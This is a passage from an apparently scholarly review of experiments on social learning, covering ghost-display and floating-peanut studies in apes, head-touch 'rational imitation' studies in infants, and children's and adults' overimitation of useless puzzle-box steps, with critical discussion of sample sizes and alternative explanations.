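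To avoid both problems, Howard and colleagues showed five chimpanzees and two gorillas videos in which either a human hand or a mechanical claw built a tower of three blocks. An eye tracker then recorded how long each ape looked at a picture of that tower and at a picture of a new one. Animals tend to look longer at something new, so a preference for the new tower suggests that the ape remembers the old one. All seven apes preferred the new tower after watching the hand, but only four did after watching the claw. They had watched the two videos for about the same time, an average of 7.5 seconds for the hand and 6.9 for the claw. Howard and colleagues concluded that a social model improves apes' memory of an event and does not simply hold their attention.

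The evidence for that conclusion is weak. On average the apes looked longer at the new tower in both conditions, and this preference did not differ significantly between conditions. The similar viewing time also does not show that real ghost displays hold attention as well as live actors do, because the claw gave the apes something to watch.

Lack of experience with the task can also cause failure. Subiaul, Vonk and Rutherford (2011), in *The Ghosts in the Computer*, asked four-year-olds to touch three pictures on a screen in a particular order. In the ghost display, the computer showed the order by flashing a border around each picture. Guessing would give the right order about 17% of the time. Between 43% and 50% of each group that had practised this kind of task with other pictures got the order right on their first attempt, compared with only 5% to 11% of children with no practice. When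 other unpractised children watched a person touch the pictures and the borders matched the person's touches, 65% succeeded.

The children attributed agency to the computer whether or not they learned from it, and the strength of these attributions did not predict success. Subiaul and colleagues had expected children to learn better if they thought of the computer as an agent. Practice seems to have mattered more than attributing agency, although the practised and unpractised groups were in separate experiments.

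Monkeys may need a reason to care about the display. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* reports that macaques learned from a computer's choices when those choices determined whether the monkey itself got a reward. The paper suggests that earlier studies failed because they did not make this connection clear. However, the macaques learned which choice led to a reward, not how to perform an action.

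If learners fail after a ghost display, in which the objects move without an actor, then seeing the objects move was not enough for them in that setting. But learners who succeed with a live demonstrator still may not be copying the demonstrator's movements. To show that they are, a researcher would have to keep a demonstrator present and the apparent goal the same while changing only the action.

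### The floating peanut task

Tennie, Call and Tomasello's 2010 experiment came close to doing so. They put a peanut at the bottom of a clear upright tube, 25 centimetres long and too narrow for a chimpanzee to reach into. A chimpanzee could get the peanut by spitting mouthfuls of water from a nearby drinker into the tube until the peanut floated within reach. In an earlier study, only seven of 44 chimpanzees had solved this task without help, all on their first or second trial.

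In the new experiment, 27 chimpanzees that had failed alone saw demonstrations. Thirteen shared a cage with a chimpanzee that knew the solution and watched it spit water into the tube. The other 14 watched a person outside the cage pour water into the tube from a bottle. They also had a companion, which did not know the solution but took the peanut when it floated up. These 14 observers had no bottle, so they could not copy the pouring and had to get water into the tube in a way that nobody had shown them.

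Five of the 13 chimpanzees that saw spitting solved the task, as did three of the 14 that saw pouring. Both groups did significantly better than chimpanzees do without a demonstration, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Tennie and colleagues concluded that emulation could explain the successes in both groups. The three chimpanzees that succeeded after seeing only pouring are good evidence that some chimpanzees can reproduce a result they have seen by using an action they have not seen.

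The comparison between the groups is less informative, because the success rates were 38% and 21% and an experiment of this size could easily miss a real benefit from seeing the action. Tennie and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell which social element helped, because both groups had a companion in the same cage and could see a goal being pursued. They did not test whether a tube already full of water would have worked as well. Success also does not require goal emulation, since a chimpanzee that wanted the peanut needed to learn only that water would raise it.

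From these and other results, Tennie and colleagues proposed that apes learn socially only what they could in principle invent alone. On this view, a demonstration makes an invention more likely but does not transmit the action. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* challenges this view. After researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups to put a token into an apparatus for a reward, 14 others mastered the skill. Each had watched a successful chimpanzee from close by at least nine times. However, animals that fail to invent something during a study might invent it with more time. These chimpanzees also saw both the action and the result, so their success does not show which they used.

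### Failed attempts

In Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), eighteen-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to complete an act. In one case, the adult tried to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but their hands slipped off the ends. According to Carpenter and Call, these toddlers completed the act as often as toddlers who had seen the adult succeed. They did not copy the slipping. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements as the adult, and toddlers who watched it did not complete the act.

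One objection is that the objects themselves suggest the outcome. A toddler may pull on a dumbbell that comes apart, whatever the adult intended. Meltzoff included control groups to guard against the simplest form of this objection, but a failed attempt can also teach a toddler about the object. The adult's hands show where to hold the dumbbell and which way to pull, and a toddler who copies this can pull it apart without thinking about the adult's intention. The mechanical device should have given similar information, so its failure to have the same effect counts against this explanation. But the device was also strange, which may explain the result, as with ghost displays.

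In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) varied how much of the action a failed attempt contained. Each puzzle box opened in two ways, and they recorded which way the learner chose. With one set of four boxes, the adult made the right movement but her hands slipped off. Two-year-olds then chose the method she had tried more often than the baseline results predicted. With another set, the adult only gripped the right part and strained at it, and the children's choices did not differ from chance. This suggests that toddlers may rely on seeing part of the movement and not just on recognising an aim. But the children also matched complete demonstrations less often with the second set, so those boxes may have been harder to learn from.

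The 36 apes in the same study did not reliably match any kind of demonstration at first, although some copying appeared when Tennie and colleagues averaged over repeated trials. Their failure to match unfinished attempts is therefore weak evidence about whether they understand goals, since they also failed to match finished ones. The same problem affects the version of Meltzoff's test that Myowa-Yamakoshi and Matsuzawa ran with chimpanzees in 2000. Carpenter and Call report that the chimpanzees rarely opened the boxes after either kind of demonstration.

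In Call and colleagues' experiment, chimpanzees that saw someone fail to open a tube responded by trying a different action from the demonstrator's. They might have recognised the goal and looked for a better way to reach it, or they might have learned only that the tube does not open where the demonstrator had tried.

### Accidental actions

The "There!" and "Woops!" experiment that Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello published in 1998 is less open to the objection about objects. The adult performed both actions on the same object, in varying order, and an interesting result followed, such as coloured lights coming on. Infants therefore could not infer from the object which action was intended. They typically reproduced both actions when the adult said "There!" after each, so two actions were not too many for them to copy.

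Infants might nevertheless have responded to the adult's tone without working out what the adult intended. Hearing "Woops!" could have put them off an action through observational conditioning.

A later experiment by the same group, published in 2002, did not depend on such words. Carpenter and Call report that children were more successful at a task if they knew before the adult began what she was trying to do. Some had learned this by watching her use other apparatuses, but that experience could also have taught them what to expect of similar objects.

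Tomasello and Carpenter gave both kinds of test to three young chimpanzees raised in a nursery by people. They completed an act more often after seeing it left unfinished than after watching someone merely handle the objects, and they copied more intended actions than accidental ones. Carpenter and Call take this as evidence that the chimpanzees used the experimenter's goal to decide what to copy. Of these experiments, this one provides the most direct evidence of goal emulation in apes, but it tested only three animals with an unusual upbringing.

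## Head-touch experiments on infants' selective imitation

Infants show rational imitation when they copy an odd method only if the demonstrator had a choice. In the best-known tests, an adult lights a lamp by pressing it with her forehead.

Meltzoff devised the head-touch task in 1988 to study infants' memory. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light a panel with the forehead, and a week later eight of the 12 tried to do the same. Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, note that no infant in Meltzoff's control groups did this, and that it was the only one of his six test actions that infants never produced spontaneously. A head touch is therefore good evidence that an infant has copied something. The reason an infant would copy it is less clear, since a hand works at least as well.

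### The blanket experiment

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that Meltzoff's infants had noticed that the adult's hands were free. In their version, the adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. With 13 infants, she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands in view. With 14 others, she held it closed with both hands. She then lit the lamp with her forehead three times. A week later, nine of the 13 infants (69%) who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with three of the 14 (21%) who had seen her hands occupied. The 2001 paper gives these rates as 75% and 27%, which do not match its counts. The 2002 version in *Nature*, which made the experiment famous, gives 69% and 21%.

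To explain the difference, Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants apply a "principle of rational action", assuming that people pursue a goal by the most efficient means their circumstances allow. *What should a robot learn from an infant?* argues that one-year-olds who can see any two of the action, the goal and the constraints of the situation can infer the third. Its evidence comes from how long infants look at events. In one experiment, 12-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over a block to reach a larger circle. After the block was removed, they looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new to them. Other infants, who had first seen the circle jump when the block was not in its way, so that the jump served no purpose, looked equally long at both paths.

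On this principle, an adult who is clutching a blanket touches the lamp with her forehead because she has no better option. The infant has free hands and uses one. An adult whose hands are free could have used them, so the infant concludes that the forehead must have some advantage and tries it.

The infants' behaviour complicates this explanation. All of them used their hands at some point, and nine of the 12 who used their heads had already lit the lamp by hand, so they knew that a hand worked. Gergely and colleagues suggested that these infants might have been looking for the adult's reason for using her head, or reminding her of the funny thing she had done.

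*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) reported similar results with younger infants and a different task. An adult walked a toy dog up to a house and made it jump in through the chimney. During the demonstration, the door was locked for half of the 32 infants and open for the rest, but it was always open when the infants took their turn. The chimney was used by 81% of infants who had seen the door open and 44% of those who had seen it locked. This support is weaker than it appears, because the significance tests were one-tailed and the two groups did not differ until the infants had taken one turn and watched the demonstration again.

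The pattern also does not appear with some actions. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors*, infants the same age as those in Gergely's study watched an adult hit a cup with her elbow while her hands were free. The infants hit the cup with their hands, although by the logic of the lamp experiment they should have inferred that the elbow had some advantage.

### Can infants match the adult's posture?

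Markus Paulus and his colleagues, including Bekkering from the original team, proposed in 2011 that the difference comes from how infants can move their own bodies. Watching an action activates the observer's own motor program for it, and the activation is stronger when the observer could perform the action in the same way. This process is called motor resonance. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward to touch the lamp with their heads. The adult did this too when her hands were free, but not when she was holding the blanket.

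According to Heimann and colleagues, Paulus's group tested the idea by adding new conditions. In one, the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table, so that her hands were occupied but her posture matched the infants'. In another, she held her free hands up in the air. In a third, her free hands hung beneath the blanket, which was fastened with a large button. Infants copied the head touch most when the adult's hands were on the table, whether or not she was holding balls. In a later experiment, the researchers mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without support, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

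Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that an infant may not know what a button does and could easily have thought the hidden hands were holding the blanket. This objection does not apply to the condition with the balls, which remains hard to reconcile with the idea that infants reason about constraints. However, an adult can let go of a ball more easily than a blanket that is keeping her warm.

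The way infants touch the lamp is a problem for Paulus's account. In *Beyond rational imitation* (2013), Király, Csibra and Gergely examined the first head touch of 28 infants. Only three used the forehead, while ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek. The other eight brought their heads close without making contact. If seeing the adult's movement had triggered the same movement in the infants, more of them should have used their foreheads.

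Paulus also questioned whether infants have the abilities that rational imitation would require. *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?* (Paulus, 2012) argues that an infant would have to know what the adult was able to do, relate the adult's body parts to its own, and consider what the adult could have done instead. Children of two and a half still did poorly when they had to choose, for example, whether a tall or a short person should fetch something from a high cupboard. But choosing a helper may be harder than noticing that someone's hands are full, so failing at the first does not rule out being able to do the second.

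### Distraction by the blanket

The unusual sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* by repeating the original conditions and adding two more. In the repeated conditions, they obtained the usual result, with 10 of 14 infants (71%) copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and four of 14 (29%) when her hands were occupied.

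In the first new condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant by kicking. By the time she touched the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket and had seen ample evidence that she could not use her hands. If infants reasoned about her constraints, few should have copied her, but 11 of 15 (73%) used their heads. In the second new condition, the adult's hands were free, but she placed two red smiley faces on the table to distract the infants. Eight of 15 (53%) copied her, which did not differ significantly from the rate in either original condition.

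Copying by infants who had grown used to the blanket is the best single piece of evidence against rational imitation. It also counts against motor resonance, because the adult's hands were not on the table. The result with the smileys adds little. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), calls the drop considerable and quotes Moritz Daum, who led the research group, as saying that rational thinking "can be ruled out". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a group of 15 infants. An adult who has spent five minutes kicking a ball may also have taught the infant that she likes doing things without her hands.

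Direct evidence of distraction has been hard to find. Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017) tracked people's eyes during such demonstrations and found no sign in where they looked that the adult's constraints had distracted them (*Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*). In the original experiment, six of the 11 infants who did not copy the occupied adult pointed at her a week later, often smiling or giggling. Gergely and colleagues took this as proof that the infants remembered the head touch, but the infants might have been remembering the blanket.

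### Demonstrations as teaching

By 2013, Király and Gergely had given up part of their original explanation. With Csibra, they conceded that it was almost impossible to refute, because infants counted as rational whether or not they copied the head touch. If they did copy it, they could be said to have a reason that nobody could identify.

Their new explanation draws on the theory of natural pedagogy, which Csibra and Gergely had developed in the meantime. According to this theory, cues such as eye contact and child-directed speech lead infants to expect that an adult is about to show them something new and worth knowing. They will then learn a method even if they cannot see why anyone would use it, which helps them learn about tools and customs whose workings are not obvious. Efficiency still helps them decide which parts of the demonstration to learn. When the adult's hands are occupied,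 infants can see why she uses her head, and they learn only that touching the lamp lights it. When her hands are free, they also learn that one is supposed to touch the lamp with the head, because they see no other reason for her to do so.

On this view, infants who press the lamp by hand and then put their mouths to it have two goals, to light the lamp and to bring their head into contact with it. Király and colleagues therefore regard the behaviour as a kind of emulation, even though it looks like imitation.

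They tested the theory with 69 infants aged 14 months. For about half, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact between head touches. The others played on the floor two metres away while an adult came in, lit the lamp with her head and left, without ever looking at or speaking to them. She used a buzzer to attract their attention, and a hidden light signalled when they were watching. When the adult addressed the infants, 65% copied the head touch if her hands were free and 24% if they were occupied. When she ignored them, the rates were 29% and 44%, which did not differ significantly. The infants watched for about the same time in all four groups.

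The rival accounts do not easily explain this result, because the blanket and the adult's posture were the same whether or not she addressed the infant. But the result does not show that infants need pedagogical cues to learn an arbitrary method, since 13 of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored used their heads, and hardly any infant does that without a demonstration. The infants she ignored were also farther away and had toys and a parent to play with.

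In a second experiment, the adult always addressed the infants and had her hands free. When she stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only one of 14 infants copied her. Pedagogical cues are evidently not enough if the action achieves nothing. When the lamp did light up, nine of 13 infants copied her a week later when she was present, and nine of 18 did when she was absent. Király and colleagues concluded that the infants wanted to use what they had learned, not to please her. The difference between 69% and 50% was not significant, but the groups were so small that the adult's presence could still have had some effect.

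### Speakers of the infant's own language

If infants copy odd methods to learn the customs of their group, they should copy members of that group more than outsiders. A 2013 experiment found that 14-month-olds copied the head touch more from a person on video who spoke their language than from one who spoke a foreign language. A 2015 study of 19-month-olds found the same preference with demonstrators on video but not with live ones.

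Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* (2022), ran the test again with live demonstrators and 48 Hungarian infants of about 19 months. A woman greeted the infant and told a story in either Hungarian or Turkish. Then, with her hands free, she silently lit the lamp with her forehead, smiling at the infant between touches. Thirteen of the 16 infants (81%) who had heard Hungarian copied her, compared with four of the 16 (25%) who had heard Turkish. Of the 16 infants who saw no demonstration, two used their heads.

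The adult's constraints and posture were the same in both languages, so they cannot explain this difference. Both women also made eye contact and smiled, so these cues were not enough when the speaker was foreign. However, only one woman spoke each language, and the infants may have liked one more than the other, even though they had played with both beforehand and watched both attentively. Even if language made the difference, the infants might have copied the Hungarian speaker because they felt closer to her, without expecting her to be a better guide to local customs.

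### Experiments that found no difference

Heimann and colleagues expected to replicate the blanket effect but did not. In their first study, 30 children with an average age of 16.6 months came to a laboratory in Sweden and handled the lamp about half an hour after the demonstration. Half of them copied the head touch, whether the adult's hands had been visible or covered. The second study took place at home or in day care with 33 children about three months younger, and again showed almost no difference between the two conditions.

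| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult addressed infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignored infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Heimann and colleagues, laboratory | 5 of 10 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
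| Heimann and colleagues, home or day care | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The Swedish adults did not shiver or say they were cold, so the children may not have understood why the blanket was there. Heimann and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that a 2009 study by Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben found the effect in 12-month-olds who were given no spoken explanation. But infants in that study responded to the constraint only when the adult's hands were tied to the table. The children tested at home had also tried out the lamp for at least 40 seconds before the demonstration.

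The Swedish studies tested 63 children in total, so they cannot rule out a difference of about 20 percentage points, but their results are hard to reconcile with the differences of more than 40 points in the earlier experiments. The results are also hard to reconcile with the rival explanations, because the blanket should have distracted the Swedish infants too, and it kept the adult's hands off the table as it had elsewhere.

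When the rows are simply added together, excluding infants whom the adult ignored, 60% of infants copied when the adult's hands were free and 34% when they were occupied. The effect is probably real under some conditions, but it is smaller and more fragile than the 2002 result suggested. The experiments no longer provide good evidence that infants copy the head touch because they have worked out what the adult could have done instead. They do show that many infants copy an arbitrary method they have no practical need for, sometimes a week after seeing it, and that they usually get the result in their own way first. Because the same infant emulates and then imitates within a minute, it makes little sense to ask whether infants emulate or imitate.

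### Chimpanzees and dogs

In 2007, Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues reported that chimpanzees raised by humans also imitate rationally. Paulus finds this puzzling, because chimpanzees in a 2009 study by Vonk and Subiaul did not seem to know what people are able to do. When asking one of two people for a tray of food, they failed to choose the one whose arms or legs were free to move it. As with the children and the high cupboard, choosing whom to ask may require more than noticing a constraint. But *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes rational imitation as depending on things an observer cannot see, such as intentions and causes, whereas a chimpanzee could pass a version of the blanket test by responding only to what it sees.

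Range, Virányi and Huber published a version for dogs the same year. Their dogs watched another dog pull a rod with its paw while its mouth was either free or holding a ball, and used their own paws more often if the demonstrator's mouth had been free. In 2011, Kaminski and colleagues proposed another explanation that did not require dogs to judge whether an action was rational. Beisert and colleagues consider it similar to their own account of infants, and think that finding the effect in dogs at all is a reason to look for a simple cause. A ball in another dog's mouth is at least as likely to distract a dog as a blanket is to distract an infant, so the experiment is weak evidence that dogs take a demonstrator's constraints into account.

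## Puzzle-box experiments on why children copy useless actions

Children copy odd actions that work, such as touching a lamp with the forehead to light it, but they also copy steps that have no effect, as Horner and Whiten found with their transparent box. The children may have thought the useless step helped, since remote controls and many other devices work without a visible connection. Or they may have known that it did nothing and copied it for another reason. Many later experiments bear on which explanation is right.

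### Automatic causal encoding

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argued that children copy useless actions because they mistakenly believe the actions are part of how the object works. In their account, a child who watches an adult deliberately handle an unfamiliar object automatically forms this belief about every deliberate action, a process they call automatic causal encoding. It usually serves children well, because they grow up among tools whose workings they cannot see, but it misleads them when an adult adds a pointless step.

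If this is right, copying should be hard to prevent. Lyons, Young and Keil tested this by first training 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, one of them a plastic jar that he tapped with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He asked which actions he "had to do" and which were silly, praised correct answers and, on all but the last two containers, corrected wrong ones. He then used both useful and useless steps to get a toy turtle out of a mostly transparent object that was new to the child. He told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room.

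Each child tried two of three such objects. For comparison, 62 other children had the same training but did not see the objects opened. The odds that a child would operate the useless mechanism were higher after a demonstration, by a factor of 147 for the Puzzle Box, 22 for the Cage and five for the Dome. Children who did best in training copied as much as the rest. However, the training had taught the children only to identify useless steps, and nobody had yet told them to leave such steps out.

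The next test took place after the children thought the experiment was over. The experimenter gave each child a prize, then pretended to worry that his assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back for the next participant and asked the child to check while he hurried to get ready. Copying did not fall significantly for the Cage or the Dome. It fell for the Puzzle Box, but children still operated its useless mechanism four times as often as those who had seen no demonstration. A 2015 study by McGuigan and Robertson got a different result with children of similar ages. According to Hoehl and colleagues, most children in that study copied useless steps during the experiment but switched to the efficient method once it was officially over.

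Lyons, Young and Keil also gave 29 new children a direct warning. The experimenter reminded them of the feather, said he might do something else that was "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. They did not copy significantly less than the unwarned children. But with only about 15 children per object, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

The children did not copy every detail. The useless step with the Cage was turning a metal basket, which was awkward to do by its top handle. Of the children who copied this step after seeing the experimenter use that handle, 78% found an easier way to turn the basket. Lyons, Young and Keil reason that children who cared about efficiency would not have turned it at all unless they thought it necessary. But a child who thought turning the basket was a rule of the game would also have chosen the easier way.

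In the last experiment, the useless step could not have worked. The experimenter did something useless to one half of an object called the Igloo before getting the turtle out of the other half. The halves were joined by a connector for some children and stood apart for others. The odds of copying were about five times as high when the halves were joined. When they were apart, children did not operate the useless part significantly more than children who had seen no demonstration.

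Even three-month-olds react with surprise when objects seem to affect each other without touching. Lyons, Young and Keil therefore argue that the gap kept children from forming the false belief. The result is hard to explain if children copy only to please the adult or to join in, because the gap should then make no difference. But the result comes from only 29 children and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

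Children sometimes copy actions that do not involve touching the object, such as the gestures in Clay and Tennie's experiment. Hoehl and colleagues point out that the experimenter stayed in the room in that experiment, while the children in Lyons's study were alone. They suggest that children may need some social pressure to copy a step that cannot work.

Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011), in *The scope and limits of overimitation*, tested whether children would still copy when copying put them at a disadvantage. Children raced an orangutan puppet to retrieve a reward, and kept using the inefficient method they had seen even though it made them lose repeatedly. Lyons and colleagues took this as a sign that the copying is involuntary. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought everyone, including the puppet, was supposed to use that method, and were playing fair. Children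 in the 2011 experiments left out actions that the adult seemed to perform by accident. This fits automatic causal encoding, which applies only to deliberate actions, but a child learning the rules of a game would also leave out accidental actions.

### Copying everything first and refining later

A child might copy a step without any belief about what it does. Whiten, Horner and Marshall-Pescini (2005) proposed that children follow a rule of thumb and copy whatever they see someone do on purpose, because deliberate actions usually have a function. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) outlined a version in which children assume that all the actions are somehow relevant, copy them all at first, and can refine the method later.

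The rule of thumb assumes less than automatic causal encoding because it does not require children to misunderstand the object. Evidence that children are unsure what a step does therefore counts against only automatic causal encoding, while evidence that they keep copying a step after learning that it is useless counts against both.

Horner and Whiten's children did little refining, although the fresh demonstration before each new attempt may have encouraged them to keep copying.

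Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, provide some support for the rule of thumb. They showed 89 preschoolers an incident in which one person did something wrong and another helped. The children then copied useless steps equally from both people. They preferred the helper's way only when they knew more than one way to do the task. This suggests that they copied by default at first and became more selective when they had alternatives.

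### Learning a shorter way

Children who copy a step because they think it works should stop when they see someone succeed without it. Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues tested this with five-year-olds in 2014. An adult first performed four actions that had no effect: she clapped, moved a lever on a box back and forth, tapped a magnetic rod on her palm three times and pushed a button with the rod. She then lifted a flap and used the rod to pull out a marble. Each child took a turn alone, watched a second adult get the marble using only the flap and the rod, and then took another turn alone.

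Each adult was either communicative or non-communicative. Communicative adults had played a warm-up game with the child and spoke to the child during the demonstration. Non-communicative adults were strangers who never spoke to the child or made eye contact. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied the first adult's useless steps about equally often in both cases, so copying did not require pedagogical cues. The second adult then got the marble out by the short method. Children switched to that method if she was communicative, but if she was not, those who had learned the long method from a communicative adult kept using it.

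If these children held on to a false belief, it must have been unusually resistant to evidence. The result also fits poorly with the idea that children refine a method as soon as they see how. But they copied clapping and palm-tapping least and the useless steps performed on the box more often, as they would if they were at least partly concerned with what might affect the marble.

In a 2018 study of five-year-olds, Schleihauf and colleagues kept the reward visible throughout, so the children could see that the useless steps did nothing to it. The children copied the steps anyway, even when alone. In another condition, children saw the efficient method first. None of them then performed a useless step, though some children do so without having seen any demonstration. When a second adult demonstrated the method with useless steps, a few children adopted some of them, but the overall rate rose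 only to the level found in children who had seen no demonstration. The method children see first therefore seems to matter a good deal.

Other experiments have found that children add useless steps to a short method they already know. In *Optimizing imitation*, Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed preschoolers a video of a two-step way to get a star out of a box with a clear cover, let them try it, and then showed them a four-step way. The children copied both methods, including the irrelevant steps in the second. Speidel and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which five- and six-year-olds saw an inefficient method, then an efficient one, then the inefficient one again, and switched each time to the method they had just seen. Children who have already got the reward by an easier route can hardly think the extra steps are necessary. They may think they are being asked to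 do something different this time.

Children may copy fewer useless actions after exploring an object themselves than after watching someone use it. Wood, Kendal and Flynn (2013) let some five-year-olds explore a reward container and had a puppet show others how to open it. Both groups then saw other ways of opening it that included useless steps. The children who had watched the puppet often added these steps to their own methods and switched between solutions from one attempt to the next. Those who had explored the container were less likely to copy the useless steps. This is consistent with children copying partly because they are unsure how an object works. However, Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, cite considerable evidence that children go on copying useless steps after exploring an apparatus or becoming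 familiar with it.

### Steps that children call silly

In a 2011 study, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson asked five-year-olds what they were going to do with an object and why. The children could explain the useful step, but only 10% of those who planned to perform the useless one gave a causal reason for it, and the rest could not justify it. Their answers suggest uncertainty more than a firm belief that the useless step works, though Kenward and colleagues acknowledged that children may have beliefs they cannot put into words.

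In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tried to use objects that children could not misunderstand. They gave 94 children, aged five to eight, tasks such as taking a toy duck out of a simple transparent box, building a tower of three blocks and folding a paper fan. The demonstrator added a useless movement to each task, such as tapping the box lid twice or turning a block all the way round. An experimenter asked the children to reach the goal as quickly as they could, but 62% copied at least one useless movement.

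Afterwards, the children watched clips of the actions and rated them on a five-point scale, with a smartly dressed man at the sensible end and a clown at the silly end. They rated the useless movements as sillier than the useful ones. This difference was larger for movements they had copied than for those they had not, though that result was only just significant (p = 0.05). Because the children gave their ratings after their own attempts, a child who had tapped the lid and seen nothing happen had extra evidence that tapping was silly.

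In a later experiment, *Are you watching me*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2018) gave 86 children aged four to eleven plain transparent boxes and versions of the same boxes with extra buttons, switches or decorations that did nothing. Unlike in the earlier work, how well a child's ratings distinguished sensible from silly actions did not predict how much the child copied. But with the decorated boxes, children were slightly worse at making this distinction and copied slightly more, averaging 1.31 useless steps out of two compared with 1.13 for the plain boxes.

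Children can therefore copy a step without believing that it works. Many copy steps that they call silly, and Hoehl and colleagues' review describes experiments in which children copied an action performed after the box was open. But uncertainty about how an object works does seem to increase copying, judging by the results with the Igloo, the decorated boxes and children's own exploration. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* identifies two more such influences, the usefulness of the tool and the child's earlier failures. Marsh and colleagues suggested in 2014 that causal mistakes may matter more before the age of five and social motives more afterwards. That would help to reconcile their results with those of Lyons, Young and Keil, whose participants were three to five. Researchers have proposed several such social motives.

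### Changes with age

With the transparent box that Horner and Whiten designed, people copy more useless steps as they get older, whereas children should grow out of copying if they did it only because they misunderstood objects. Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-olds copy almost none of the useless steps, that the rate rises by about 45% by preschool age and then slowly from three to six, and that adults copy nearly all of them. The early part of this rise is compatible with automatic causal encoding. Lyons, Young and Keil had predicted it, arguing that children come to rely more on other people to learn how things work. But automatic causal encoding does not easily explain why adults copy more than preschoolers, since adults are unlikely to be more confused about a transparent box.

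Children may copy more useless steps as they get older partly because their memory improves. Useless steps make a demonstration longer, so a two-year-old who leaves them out may have forgotten them. To control for this, Speidel and colleagues demonstrated the same four steps on a box that was either locked, which made three of the steps useful, or unlocked, which made only one useful. Older preschoolers copied more than younger ones in both cases, so the increase is not specific to useless steps.

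A 2014 experiment by Subiaul and Schilder also suggests that memory affects how often children copy useless actions. Three- and four-year-olds watched an adult touch pictures on a screen in a particular order, tapping one of them twice. The children had practised the task and knew that one tap was enough. They copied the double tap more often when there were two pictures to remember than when there were three.

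Adults often copy useless steps even when they know the steps are unnecessary. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, had people watch others open a puzzle box by either a short method or a long one that included five useless actions. Those who had seen only the long method performed an average of 3.7 useless actions. Those who had seen both methods equally often averaged 1.0, and those who had seen three long demonstrations and one short one averaged 2.8.

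When the experimenters then asked this last group to check whether a second box, supposedly for the next participant, contained a reward, the average fell to 0.5 or less. These adults clearly knew that the steps were unnecessary, and had copied them because of something about the experiment. Most of the copying remained after the similar test with the turtles, but Lyons's children, unlike these adults, had not seen the short method.

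Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, found that some adults copied useless actions even when they did not know they were in an experiment, in this case as zoo visitors. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* reports that adults copied useless steps even under time pressure with money at stake, but that fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was another participant.

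Children do not always copy more useless actions as they get older. In a 2015 study by Freier and colleagues, five-year-olds copied fewer useless steps than three-year-olds when the task was familiar, such as making a sandwich. In a 2018 experiment by Marsh and colleagues, age did not predict copying.

### How the procedure changes the rates

Whether researchers find an age difference can depend on whether the demonstration is live or on video. In a 2007 study by McGuigan and colleagues, five-year-olds copied at similar rates from both. Three-year-olds copied about as much as five-year-olds from a live demonstrator, but after the video they performed no more useless steps than children who had seen no demonstration. A researcher who used only the video would have concluded that overimitation develops between three and five. In Marsh and colleagues' 2014 experiment, children copied an average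 of 2.9 of five useless movements from a live demonstrator and 1.2 from a video, and copying increased with age only when the demonstrator was live.

What the adult does during the child's turn also affects copying. In 2018, Marsh and colleagues had the experimenter watch the child, leave the room, or stay seated with her back turned. Children copied an average of 2.77 useless steps out of four whether she watched or left, but 1.83 when she turned her back. The children may have suspected that an absent adult could still see them, or they may have taken the turned back as a snub and lost interest in doing things her way. Either way, leaving a child alone does not necessarily remove social influence, which weakens one of the main arguments Lyons, Young and Keil used.

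Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan found in 2016 that children copied more useless steps when the experimenter offered to show them "how to get the toy out" than when she offered to show them "one way" to do it. When children ask questions, many experimenters reply with a stock phrase such as "do it however you want", but Marin and colleagues note that papers seldom report what else children said or how the experimenter replied. Researchers also often don't make clear whether children can keep the reward, which could affect how hard they try to do what the adult seems to want.

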